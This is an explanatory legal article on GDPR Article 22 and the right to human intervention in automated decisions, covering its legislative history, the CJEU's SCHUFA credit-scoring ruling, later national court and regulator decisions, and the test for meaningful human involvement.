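# The right to human intervention in automated decisions under GDPR Article 22

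## What Article 22 says and where it came from

Someone applies for a loan on a bank's website, and the bank's software rejects the application. No employee has looked at it, and the customer cannot see why it was rejected.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, governs decisions like that one. It prohibits them in principle if they seriously affect the person, but permits them in three situations. In most permitted cases, the person is entitled to have a human review the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives the loan example in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* and adds that even a customer who knew an algorithm had made the decision would struggle to find out whether it discriminated.

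The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the bank. The data subject is the person the data are about.

### The four paragraphs

The basic rule in paragraph 1 gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

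The leading ruling on Article 22 is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The judges split paragraph 1 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant. If any of these is not met, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does.

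Paragraph 2 lifts the rule if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Meeting an exception does not by itself make the processing lawful. The Court of Justice held that a controller relying on an authorising law must also respect the general principles in Article 5, such as accuracy and data minimisation, and have one of the legal grounds in Article 6 for using personal data.

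Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must protect the person's interests with suitable measures, which must include the rights to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law, because the safeguards for those must come from the authorising law. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, written in 2017 before the GDPR applied, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this gap might leave many automated decisions without the named safeguards. The Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap by holding in SCHUFA that the authorising law must itself provide at least the same three rights.

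Paragraph 4 restricts the use of special category data, which the GDPR protects most strictly. This category covers data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data that identify someone. Even a decision that fits one of the exceptions cannot be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use, or the use is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of a law. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

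### What Recital 71 adds

The GDPR opens with a long preamble of numbered recitals, in which the lawmakers explain their reasons. Recital 71 covers Article 22 and is longer than the article itself.

The recital gives two examples of decisions the rule covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involvement. It also mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise. The recital goes further than the article in saying that controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects, and that automated decisions of this type should not concern a child. Its list of safeguards also includes the right to an explanation of the decision that the software reached, which is not in the article.

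The last item, the right to an explanation, appears in a recital rather than in the article. Articles create rights and duties. Recitals help readers understand a law's purpose but do not themselves bind anyone, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) note in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. Wachter and colleagues compared the drafts and found that the European Parliament wanted the right in the article, the Council (the member states' governments) preferred it in a recital, and the European Commission proposed no such right. The Council's version prevailed. Wachter and colleagues concluded that lawmakers left the right out of the article on purpose, and that a person cannot claim an explanation based on the recital alone.

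A recital cannot be the basis for a claim by itself, but it can settle what a binding provision means, because judges read the articles in its light. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied on Recital 71 twice, first to show that "decision" has a broad meaning and then to spell out which safeguards an authorising law must contain.

The recital also uses "human intervention" in two senses. In its recruiting example, "without any human intervention", the phrase refers to a person taking part before the decision. In the "right to obtain human intervention", it refers to a person reviewing the decision afterwards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also uses both senses. It defines automated processing by the absence of human intervention, then lists human intervention among the safeguards. The two have opposite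 legal consequences, so they need separate names. *Human involvement* is a person's part in making the decision, before it takes effect. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. *Human intervention* is a person's review of a solely automated decision, after the software has made it and at the data subject's request. The controller owes it only if Article 22 applies.

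### Who interprets and applies the rule

Every member state has at least one supervisory authority, a data protection regulator such as the Dutch AP or the French CNIL, which takes complaints, investigates controllers and can fine them. Anyone can challenge an authority's binding decision about them in a national court. If that court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can ask the Court of Justice. The national court still decides the case, but it must follow the answer, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the Court of Justice explains in its press release on SCHUFA. This route is slow. The applicant in SCHUFA complained to the authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and the Court of Justice answered in December 2023.

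The supervisory authorities act together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines on how to read the GDPR. The main guidance on Article 22 comes from the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body named after an article of the EU's previous data protection law. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) date from October 2017, with a revised final version from February 2018, and the EDPB later endorsed them. The guidelines are advisory, and a court may depart from them, but companies tend to treat them as more than advice because a controller that departs from them risks contradicting the regulators who would investigate it.

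### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea behind Article 22 comes from France's data protection act of January 1978, which is almost forty years older than the GDPR. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reproduces the relevant sections in translation. Under Section 2, a court ruling that appraised human conduct could not rest on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. A government body or company appraising someone could use such processing, but could not base the decision *solely* on it. The word "solely", on which so much of Article 22 now depends, was therefore first used in the milder of the two rules. Section 3 entitled people to know and dispute the data and logic behind results used against them.

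Few countries followed. Portugal adopted a similar provision in 1991 and Spain in 1992, and Bygrave counts less than a handful of such laws in all before the EU acted. According to Thouvenin and colleagues, France insisted on including the rule in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Unlike a regulation, a directive does not apply directly, so each member state has to turn it into national law.

Article 15 of the Directive told member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that rested solely on automated processing. The processing also had to be of data "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of the individual, such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Bygrave thought this condition would exclude a cash machine refusing money to someone with an empty account, but not a refusal based on an automated analysis of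 the person's payment history. Article 22 no longer states the condition explicitly, and scholars disagree about whether it still applies.

The exceptions were looser in 1995 as well. A contract justified an automated decision without further safeguards if the person got what they had asked for, on the assumption that someone who gets a loan has nothing to complain about. Bygrave pointed out that this is false, because applicants may get a smaller loan on worse terms than they deserved if the program leaves out relevant details of their lives. If the person did not get what they had asked for, the Directive required suitable safeguards, such as arrangements for them to put their point of view. It did not name a right to human intervention, but the Commission had something like it in mind. Its 1992 commentary suggested that a lender could delay its final answer after a bad score until someone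 had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The Commission gave two reasons for the rule while the Directive was still a draft. In 1990 it wrote of people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. If a powerful institution decides on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone, the person loses the chance to influence the outcome. In 1992 it added the concern that officials may give too much weight to results from sophisticated software, because they look objective and beyond dispute, and so abdicate responsibility. Bygrave reads a third concern, human dignity, into these passages. On that view, judgment by machine would be objectionable even if the machine made no mistakes.

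All three arguments have been challenged. Thouvenin and colleagues doubt the dignity argument because humans can also offend dignity by treating people as objects. They also reject the assumption that machines decide worse than humans, who are often tired, biased or reliant on rules of thumb. The worry about deference does not fit the rule neatly. It concerns an official who follows the computer, and a rule confined to *solely* automated decisions covers that situation only if following the computer does not count as taking part. The Commission seems to have seen this problem, writing in 1992 that data processing could assist a decision, but "human judgement must have its place".

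Article 15 seems to have had little effect in practice. Bygrave predicted this in 2000. He compared the right to a house of cards because so many conditions had to hold at once, and fully automated decisions of the relevant type still seemed far from widespread. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe the Directive as a whole as poorly enforced and poorly obeyed, and blame paltry fines. Wachter and colleagues note that German courts read "solely" strictly in earlier cases about SCHUFA, so even slight human involvement could take a decision outside the rule. This evidence is indirect and includes no count of cases. But in 2022, twenty-seven years after the Directive, scholars were still waiting for the Court of Justice to rule on what kind of right the phrase "right not to be subject to" created.

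The phrase nearly disappeared during the drafting of the GDPR. The Commission's proposal covered "measures based on profiling", and the Parliament turned that into a right to object to profiling. The Council then brought back a provision on automated decisions close to the old Article 15, with explicit consent as a new exception. In *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) thought the result looked stronger than its predecessor but doubted that it would make much practical difference to automated profiling.

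### A prohibition, or a right the person must invoke

Lawyers could read the 1995 phrase in two ways, and Article 22 has the same ambiguity. It could mean that controllers may not take such decisions unless an exception applies, or that they may take them until the person objects.

Under the Directive, some member states prohibited automated decisions, while others left it to individuals to object. Wachter and colleagues list Austria, Belgium, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and Ireland as countries that enacted a general prohibition. The United Kingdom let people request that no automated decision be made about them. Thouvenin and colleagues add that Italy prohibited some automated decisions and gave people a right to object to others. The Directive allowed these differences, but the GDPR is a regulation and is supposed to mean the same thing in every member state.

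The best textual argument for a prohibition, made by both Mendoza and Bygrave and the Working Party, is based on the consent exception. If paragraph 1 only gave people a right they could choose to exercise, someone content to let software decide could leave it unused, and an exception for explicit consent would be unnecessary. The exception has a function only if the decision would be unlawful without it. The Working Party also noted that controllers must tell people about the right to object in Article 21, while Article 22 contains no such duty. Lawmakers who meant to create another right to object would presumably have put it in Article 21.

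The plain wording supports the other side. The article gives the data subject a "right" in the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions as well as the English, and it appears under the heading *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*. Another argument rests on Articles 13 and 14, which require a controller to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". Tosoni (2021), in *The right to object to automated individual decisions*, is among the scholars who argue that it would be odd to make controllers announce a practice that the same law forbids. Those who read the article as a prohibition reply that the duty concerns only decisions that an exception permits. Thouvenin and colleagues answer that, in that case, the lawmakers should have referred to paragraph 2, which contains the exceptions, and that a person who has given valid consent already knows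 about the decision.

This answer is less damaging than it looks. The GDPR describes the type of decision in paragraph 1, so a drafter would refer to that paragraph to name the type, whether or not it was a prohibition. The consent exception is harder to explain away, and even Thouvenin and colleagues, who read Article 22 as a right to object, call it a powerful argument. Other arguments can support either reading. The EU's separate directive on police data explicitly tells member states to prohibit comparable decisions. One camp infers that the GDPR should match it, while the other infers that lawmakers knew how to write a prohibition and chose different words in the GDPR.

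Most scholars favoured reading Article 22 as a prohibition. Thouvenin and Früh took that view in 2018 but argued the opposite with Henseler in 2022. Wachter and colleagues considered both readings viable and urged lawmakers to settle the matter before the GDPR began to apply, but lawmakers did not do so. By 2022, one Austrian and two Dutch courts had treated Article 22 as a prohibition, but none explained how it had reached that conclusion.

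In SCHUFA the Court of Justice took the same view. It held that paragraph 1 lays down a "prohibition in principle", which can be infringed even if no individual invokes it. An automated decision within the article is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies and the controller meets the specific requirements of paragraphs 3 and 4. The Court dealt with the point in one short paragraph, citing its Advocate General (the adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule), and did not go through the scholars' arguments. It treated the duties to inform as extra obligations meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, and evidently saw no contradiction between them and a prohibition. The reasoning is thin for such an old dispute, but the answer binds national courts unless lawmakers change the text. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025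 proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, contains a redraft of the article.

The choice between a right to object and a prohibition matters most to someone who never learns that software made the decision. Suppose the loan applicant assumes that a bank employee read her application, and that none of the exceptions covers the bank. If Article 22 were a right to object, the refusal would be lawful under this article until she objected. She would not object, because she would have to know that the decision was automated and be willing to act on it. She would not get the safeguards of paragraph 3 either, because those apply to decisions within an exception, and nobody would have asked the bank to show that it had one. Wachter and colleagues called this a loophole. Under a prohibition, the bank is in breach from the first refusal. A supervisory authority can act without a complaint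 from her, and can fine the bank whether or not the decision harmed her.

The ruling does not help her in the same way when an exception applies. The bank may then let software decide, and a human reviews the decision only if she asks. Human intervention therefore still depends on her knowing that software made the decision, a weakness that the prohibition removed from paragraph 1.

### The order of questions

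A controller planning an automated system, or a court judging one, has to answer these questions in turn:

1. Is there a decision about a person, with a legal or similarly significant effect?
2. Did software alone take it, or was there meaningful human involvement?
3. If software alone took it, does a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent permit it, and does it rest on special category data?
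4. What must the controller tell the person about the decision and the logic behind it?
5. If the person asks, can they obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision?
6. If the controller has failed on any of these points, what can the supervisory authority or the court do about it?

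## Which outputs count as decisions with serious effects

A bank that rejects a loan application makes a decision about the applicant. It was less clear whether a credit agency also makes one when it sends the bank a score. In SCHUFA, its first ruling on Article 22, the Court of Justice held that it can, so the article applies to some organisations that score people as well as to those that refuse them.

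### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy consumers are. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. According to the judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the method assumes that a person will behave like other people who share their characteristics.

A woman whom the judges call OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which items it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only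 passes on information and that its clients make the decisions about contracts.

The supervisory authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020 because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges doubted that SCHUFA merely passed information to lenders, because they thought the score normally determines whether a lender will deal with someone and on what terms.

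The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The court also saw that, under SCHUFA's defence, OQ could not get this information from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe it to her because it would not count as having made a decision, and the lender could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. SCHUFA argued that the question was inadmissible, partly because it had by then erased the disputed score, but the Court of Justice answered it.

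### How a score became a decision

The judges considered the three conditions of Article 22 in order. The GDPR does not define "decision", and they drew on Recital 71 to read the term broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The judges dealt with the second condition, that the decision must rest solely on automated processing, in one sentence. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question. The judges looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the lender handled it. The score therefore seems to stay within Article 22 even if a bank employee reads it and signs the refusal, as long as the employee nearly always follows such scores.

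For the third condition, the effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The score therefore affects the consumer at least significantly. The judges held that because the score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22.

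Genicot finds it curious that the bank's reliance on the score appears under the heading of effects, and he has a point. Everyone accepted that refusing credit is serious, and the dispute was about whether the score or the bank had caused the refusal. How far a score determines an outcome is a separate question from how serious that outcome is. A score can fully determine something that hardly affects anyone, such as which of two colours a loyalty card comes in, or play a small part in a decision that ruins someone. Article 22 ought to cover neither score. The judges' reasoning does not separate the two questions. This did no harm in OQ's case, but it leaves little guidance for cases where a score is decisive but the outcome is minor, or the reverse.

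The Court of Justice also gave a practical reason for its broad reading. If scoring were only a preparatory step, and only the bank's refusal could be a decision, there would be a risk of circumvention and "a lacuna in legal protection". The agency would escape the article's requirements, and the judges shared the Wiesbaden court's worry that people like OQ would have nobody to ask.

A credit agency makes an automated decision if it automatically calculates a score for a person's ability to meet future payments and a third party draws strongly on that score in its dealings with the person. The prohibition then applies to the agency itself unless an exception covers it. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German scoring legislation provided an exception.

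### How strongly is "strongly"?

Two invented lenders, Northbank and Southbank, buy scores from the same agency and apply the same cut-off. Of every 100 applicants who score below it, Northbank refuses 98 and Southbank refuses 55.

Northbank's record matches the judgment's "almost all cases", so Article 22 covers the agency's scores, provided Northbank really is following them. Southbank is harder to classify. It lends to 45 of every 100 people with a low score, so it must decide many cases on other grounds, and its record falls well short of the facts before the Court of Justice. But the judges set no percentage, and they used more than one phrase to describe the score's influence. If a score leads to 55 refusals in 100, the lender could be said to "draw strongly" on it, though it would be a stretch to say that the score "plays a determining role". German was the language of the case, and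 the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly".

Refusal rates are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose Southbank also refuses 50 of every 100 applicants *above* the cut-off. The score then makes almost no difference to its decisions. If it refuses only 5 of them, a low score makes refusal eleven times as likely, and the agency could not easily argue that Southbank gives the score little weight. Northbank's 98 refusals, on the other hand, might overstate the score's influence. Its staff might read every file and refuse people because of unpaid debts and low incomes, which tend to go with low scores, and they might have refused the same 98 people without seeing a score.

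It is also unclear whether the lender's general practice or the individual case counts. The judges reasoned from a general pattern, but their ruling refers to the lender's contract with "that person". Southbank's staff may weigh income and savings for most applicants but reject some after only a glance at the score, which is decisive in those cases.

### Courts that want a concrete decision

When a national court refers a question to the Court of Justice, the national court establishes the facts. The Court of Justice therefore accepted the finding about refusals "in almost all cases" without investigating how German banks lend. Genicot observes that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. A court with different facts could thus apply the ruling faithfully and conclude that a score is not a decision.

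*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025) concerns a man who wanted to stop a credit agency from scoring him automatically and from passing such scores to its clients. In July 2025, the judges of Munich's higher regional court announced that they unanimously intended to dismiss his appeal. They held that a score kept inside the agency affects nobody, and that a score sent to a client falls under Article 22 only if the client's decision depends decisively on it. National courts must check this in every case, because the Court of Justice had not said how much reliance is enough. The man had not described any contract he had lost because of his score.

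The Munich court also doubted that lenders rely on scores as heavily as the Wiesbaden court had found. German law requires lenders to consider other circumstances, such as income, assets and security for the loan. The agency also sent its clients the facts behind the score, and in this man's case these included past payment problems, which he did not deny. The judges thought such a record would often be enough for a refusal by itself, and that a score matters most if the lender knows nothing specific about the customer's payment history.

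The second argument is stronger. Known defaults in an applicant's file give a lender a reason to refuse that is independent of the score, which may then add nothing. The first argument shows only what lenders are supposed to do. A lender with a legal duty to consider income could still use a computer to reject everyone below a cut-off before anybody looks at a payslip, and the judges cited no evidence of what lenders do in practice.

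Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has also required a concrete decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency what data it held on him. A lower court held that the agency had to explain the score's logic to him because such scores are a decisive factor in how its clients treat customers. The agency appealed, asking sarcastically whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

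On 11 June 2026 the judges sided with the agency and annulled the lower court's ruling. They held that the mere possibility that a client used the score is not enough. They said the lower court should have established what decision the mail-order company made about this man, whether the score decisively influenced that decision, and how the decision affected him. They cited several of their own rulings from the preceding months where they had reached the same conclusion.

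This follows from the wording of SCHUFA, which ties the status of a score to what a third party does with it. It also brings back some of the difficulty that the Court of Justice wanted to remove. OQ could at least point to a refused loan. Someone who got a loan on poor terms, or whom a shop never offered the chance to pay later, may not know that a score was involved, and asks for the information to find out. The GDPR helps a little, because people can ask an agency to name the recipients of their data and then ask those recipients what they did with it, but they have to contact each company separately and build the case themselves.

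### What the scoring company can know

If a client's conduct determines whether a score is a decision, the agency may not know whether it is making decisions. Genicot considers this the main practical difficulty with the ruling. One bank might use the score as its only criterion while another treats it as one factor among many, so the same person's score would be a decision only when the first bank uses it. Landlords, employers and insurers also see credit scores. Yet the agency must inform people about automated decisions before any client has used the score, so it would need to know in advance whether the score will count as one.

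He suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision. He points to the United States, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered it, regardless of how the score is used. This approach would be simpler to apply, but it goes beyond the judgment. It would also do more than require disclosure, because under Article 22 a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies.

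The Munich court suggested another solution, in which the agency has its clients promise by contract that they will not base a decision solely on a negative score and will always take other factors into account. This answers the objection that the agency is helpless, because it chooses its clients and sets the terms on which it sells. But a client could sign and still reject everyone below the cut-off. It would then still be drawing strongly on the score, and the agency would have an Article 22 problem as well as a claim for breach of contract.

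An agency may also know more than it seems to. In September 2025 the Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The complainant had hired a service company to find him electricity and gas contracts, and on 17 October 2023 the company applied to the supplier in his name. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer, then another rejecting him for poor creditworthiness and referring him to KSV1870 if he had questions.

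The supplier's software had fetched his "RiskIndicator" from the agency's database. He said the score was 403, on a scale where lower is better, and the supplier later suggested in a letter that it automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more. After he protested, the agency checked the score by hand and lowered it.

KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it supplied a number and had no say in whom the supplier accepted. The authority rejected this argument because the score had been a decisive criterion for the refusal, if not the only one. The timing was good evidence of that, since nobody could have checked the documents, queried a database, decided and written a message within a minute. KSV1870 also objected that it had produced the score seven weeks before the SCHUFA ruling. The authority answered that the Court of Justice interprets the law as it has always stood, unless the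 Court limits a ruling's effect in time, which it had not done. Agencies therefore cannot treat scores from before December 2023 as safe.

The authority found that both companies had made an automated decision. The supplier's decision was permitted under an exception, but the agency's was not permitted. The privacy group noyb, which represented the man, presented the outcome as a win against unlawful credit scoring (noyb, 2025), though the authority dismissed the part of the complaint that accused the supplier of breaching Article 22.

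The Munich court said the *SCHUFA* judgment had, in a manner of speaking, shifted the role of decision-maker from the lender to the agency. The Datenschutzbehörde instead found that the lender and the agency had each made a decision, and that each decision needed its own exception. The Court of Justice did not have to choose between these readings, because the complaint before it concerned only SCHUFA. It assumed for the sake of argument that the bank's refusal might also fall under the article. The Austrian reading is more convincing, because a refusal that software issues without a human is what Article 22 describes, and it would be strange if a lender could escape the article by buying a score from someone else.

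### Decisions made in stages

Credit scoring has only two stages, the score and the refusal. Many systems have more stages, and people may take part in some of them. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), published two years before the SCHUFA ruling, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified several difficulties with such systems that a rule about "a decision" does not resolve.

A process can involve humans overall and still exclude them from decisions about particular people. For example, an employer's software might reject the weakest 150 of 200 job applications and pass the other 50 to a recruiter, who reads them carefully. The employer can truthfully say that a human takes part in its hiring, and this would be enough if the whole hiring round counted as one decision. But if each rejection counts as a decision, software alone decided the outcome for three quarters of the applicants.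 The second view fits Article 22 better, since the right belongs to an individual and not to a group of applicants.

An early stage can also rule out outcomes before a human is involved. The recruiter in the example may be completely free to choose among 50 people but unable to choose anyone else. Binns and Veale therefore warned against looking only at the last step, where a human is often involved, and neglecting the automated steps that determined what reached that person.

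Binns and Veale also asked whether a system's *possible* effects count or only its actual ones. Fraud-detection software might clear nearly every payment and block a few, with serious consequences for the people affected. Article 22 applies to every check if possible effects count, but only to the blocked payments if the effects must be actual. In the second case, the bank does not know whom it must inform until the software has run. Genicot credits Binns and Veale with this point about advance information, which he uses against the SCHUFA ruling. Binns and Veale expected courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair interpretations that worked consistently across realistic systems.

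SCHUFA partly solves this by letting a court look past the last step to an earlier automated output that later steps largely follow. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's supervisory authority compared AI systems to credit agencies because organisations often use both to prepare decisions. Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the ruling to Austria's public employment service, which used software to forecast jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its advisers took account of the forecast when deciding what support to offer. The judges held that the forecast could itself be an automated decision if it decisively guided the advisers' conduct, and wanted that point established.

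The Court of Justice's ruling helps less when no single output dominates. Suppose a landlord's software combines a credit score, an income estimate and a check of past addresses, each bought from a different company, and none of them would lead to a refusal alone. The landlord's final rejection is easy to place under Article 22 if no human was involved. But because the landlord doesn't draw strongly on any one of the three inputs, they may not count as decisions themselves, and the applicant may be unable to find out how they were produced.

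Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, reported another reference to the Court of Justice about automated credit scoring and Article 22, which may give the Court a chance to say more.

### When an effect is serious enough

Because "decision" is read so broadly, Article 22 relies mainly on the third condition to exclude trivial outputs. When a filter moves an email to a spam folder, for example, that automated act affects someone, but few people would say a human should have to review it on request.

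Legal effects are easier to identify than the "similarly significant" effects that Article 22 also covers. The Working Party guidelines describe them as effects on a person's rights or legal status, or on their rights under a contract. Their examples include cancelling a contract, refusing a child or housing benefit that the law provides for, and refusing someone entry to a country. If software rejects a benefits claim, the decision therefore has a legal effect regardless of how much the claimant needed the money.

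The harder half is an effect that is not legal in form but is "similarly" significant. The guidelines say that it must be great or important enough to be worthy of attention, and give criteria that the EDPB (2025) has repeated in its own guidance on online platforms. The decision must have the potential to do at least one of these things:

- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
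- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person
- at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination

The criteria are not very exact. The first defines "significantly" with the same word, and "worthy of attention" sounds like a lower bar than "similar to a legal effect". The guidelines' examples are more useful. They list decisions about credit, access to health services, jobs, and education (such as university admission).

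The money involved need not be large. In the KSV1870 case, the supplier argued that its refusal had no significant effect because the man had found another energy contract. The Datenschutzbehörde disagreed that finding an alternative made the refusal insignificant, since he had spent time and money on the search and ended up with a less favourable supplier. It added that cancelling a contract one minute after it was formed could certainly count as a legal effect, especially when the contract was for a basic need such as household energy.

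The Munich court considered a shop's refusal to send goods on invoice much less serious. The judges wrote that a bad credit report hardly ever leads a mail-order company to turn a customer away, and that the customer just has to pay in advance, losing a privilege to which nobody is entitled. Most people would probably agree in the case of a pair of shoes. But the argument from entitlement is weak, because nobody is entitled to a loan either, and a refused loan is the standard example of a significant effect. The cases differ in how much the customer depends on the thing refused. Paying for a washing machine in instalments could matter a good deal to a family without savings, and a rule based only on the type of transaction would not account for that.

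### Rides, fares and a restricted account

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in the Netherlands to find out how the companies' software worked, and their strongest claim to that information depended on Article 22. Uber's software matches passengers with nearby drivers and sets the fare. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that matching and pricing had some influence on how Uber and its drivers carried out their contract, but did not find that this amounted to a legal or similarly significant effect. It did find such an effect in Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings, because a penalty changes what the driver is owed under the contract.

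The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result on matching and pricing in April 2023. It held that these decisions affected drivers significantly, since they bore on the income that drivers could earn, and it reached a similar result about Ola's allocation of rides. (The same litigation also dealt with drivers whom Uber had dismissed, where the main dispute was about human involvement.)

The two courts considered the same software but differed largely over what counted as the decision. Losing a single ride to another driver costs someone a few euros, and the next request may arrive a minute later. If each ride is considered separately, the district court's view is reasonable. But the software allocates and prices every ride, and a driver who does a little worse each time will be considerably poorer at the end of the month. The appeal court's view is therefore better for people who depend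 on the platform for their living. However, it makes each of the many small allocations part of something a driver may contest, and it is not obvious what a human reviewer would look at.

A restriction on a social media account raised the question of whether effects outside work and credit can be serious enough to count. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher in technology law, shared a post on X that criticised the European Commission's proposed law against online child abuse material. X's systems connected the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his account. He could still post, but other users had trouble finding him through search, and X had not told him about the restriction.

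In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 22 applied. It gave weight to Mekić's professional use of the account, because being hard to find affected his work. The restriction was temporary and took away nothing he had paid much for, so this is one of the more generous readings of "similarly significant". It also makes the result depend on the individual. Someone who uses X to follow football scores might face the same restriction and fall outside the article, even though X's software treated both users identically, regardless of how much their accounts mattered to them. To be safe, a platform would have to assume the more serious effect for everyone.

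### Recommender systems

At its broadest, Article 22 might cover software that only chooses what people see. On 17 September 2026, the EDPB adopted its final guidance on how the GDPR fits together with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the summary of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026), it says it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content through a recommender system "may constitute a 'decision'" under Article 22, notably if there can be serious consequences for individuals.

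The EDPB had explained its reasoning more fully in the September 2025 draft. It started from the SCHUFA ruling's broad concept of a decision and argued that the impact of a recommendation may be economic and social rather than legal. Its examples were systems that recommend housing or job offers. If a platform does not show a vacancy to some users, they can miss the chance to apply even though the platform has not rejected them.

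The draft treated targeted advertising in a similar way. Whether showing an advertisement significantly affects someone depends, among other things, on how intrusive the profiling is, whether the company tracks people across websites and devices, what the person expects, how the advertisement is delivered, and whether the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. These factors come from older guidance by the Working Party, which thought that most targeted advertising would not qualify but gave as a possible exception someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. The draft also called for assessing these factors separately for each advertisement. This is in tension with the driver cases, because a loan advertisement that does little harm when seen once might do a lot by the fortieth time in a week.

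Businesses and their associations submitted 18 of the 33 contributions to the public consultation. The EDPB (2026) records that their concerns included the application of Article 22 to advertising, recommender systems and the automated removal of illegal content. Meta criticised the draft for "misapplying Article 22 GDPR to ordinary recommender system operations". In response, the EDPB kept its basic claim but clarified that not all recommender systems pose risks. It also added a footnote on advertising to address the criticism that it read Article 22 too broadly.

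Meta's complaint is fair about the order of holiday photographs in a feed, which would fail any sensible test of significance, but it is less persuasive for a job platform. When employers fill a vacancy through recommendations, part of the selection happens before anyone applies, and the foreclosure that Binns and Veale described happens out of sight. The EDPB has only left open the possibility that such recommendations count as decisions with serious effects, and a claim would be difficult to bring because a person who never saw the vacancy would have no evidence to show a court. OQ had a refusal to show the Wiesbaden judges, and the Austrian energy customer had two emails sent within a minute.

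## When human involvement takes a decision outside the rule

A company whose software makes serious decisions about people can stay outside Article 22 by having an employee take part in each one, so the article's reach depends on how much the employee has to do.

If "solely" is read literally, a refusal falls outside Article 22 even when a clerk only opens it and presses Enter. German courts came close to accepting that reading under the old Directive, but supervisory authorities expect more human involvement.

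### The Working Party test

Under the Working Party guidelines, controllers cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's supervisory authority (AEPD), repeats this test and adds that many decisions commonly thought of as automated involve people to some degree.

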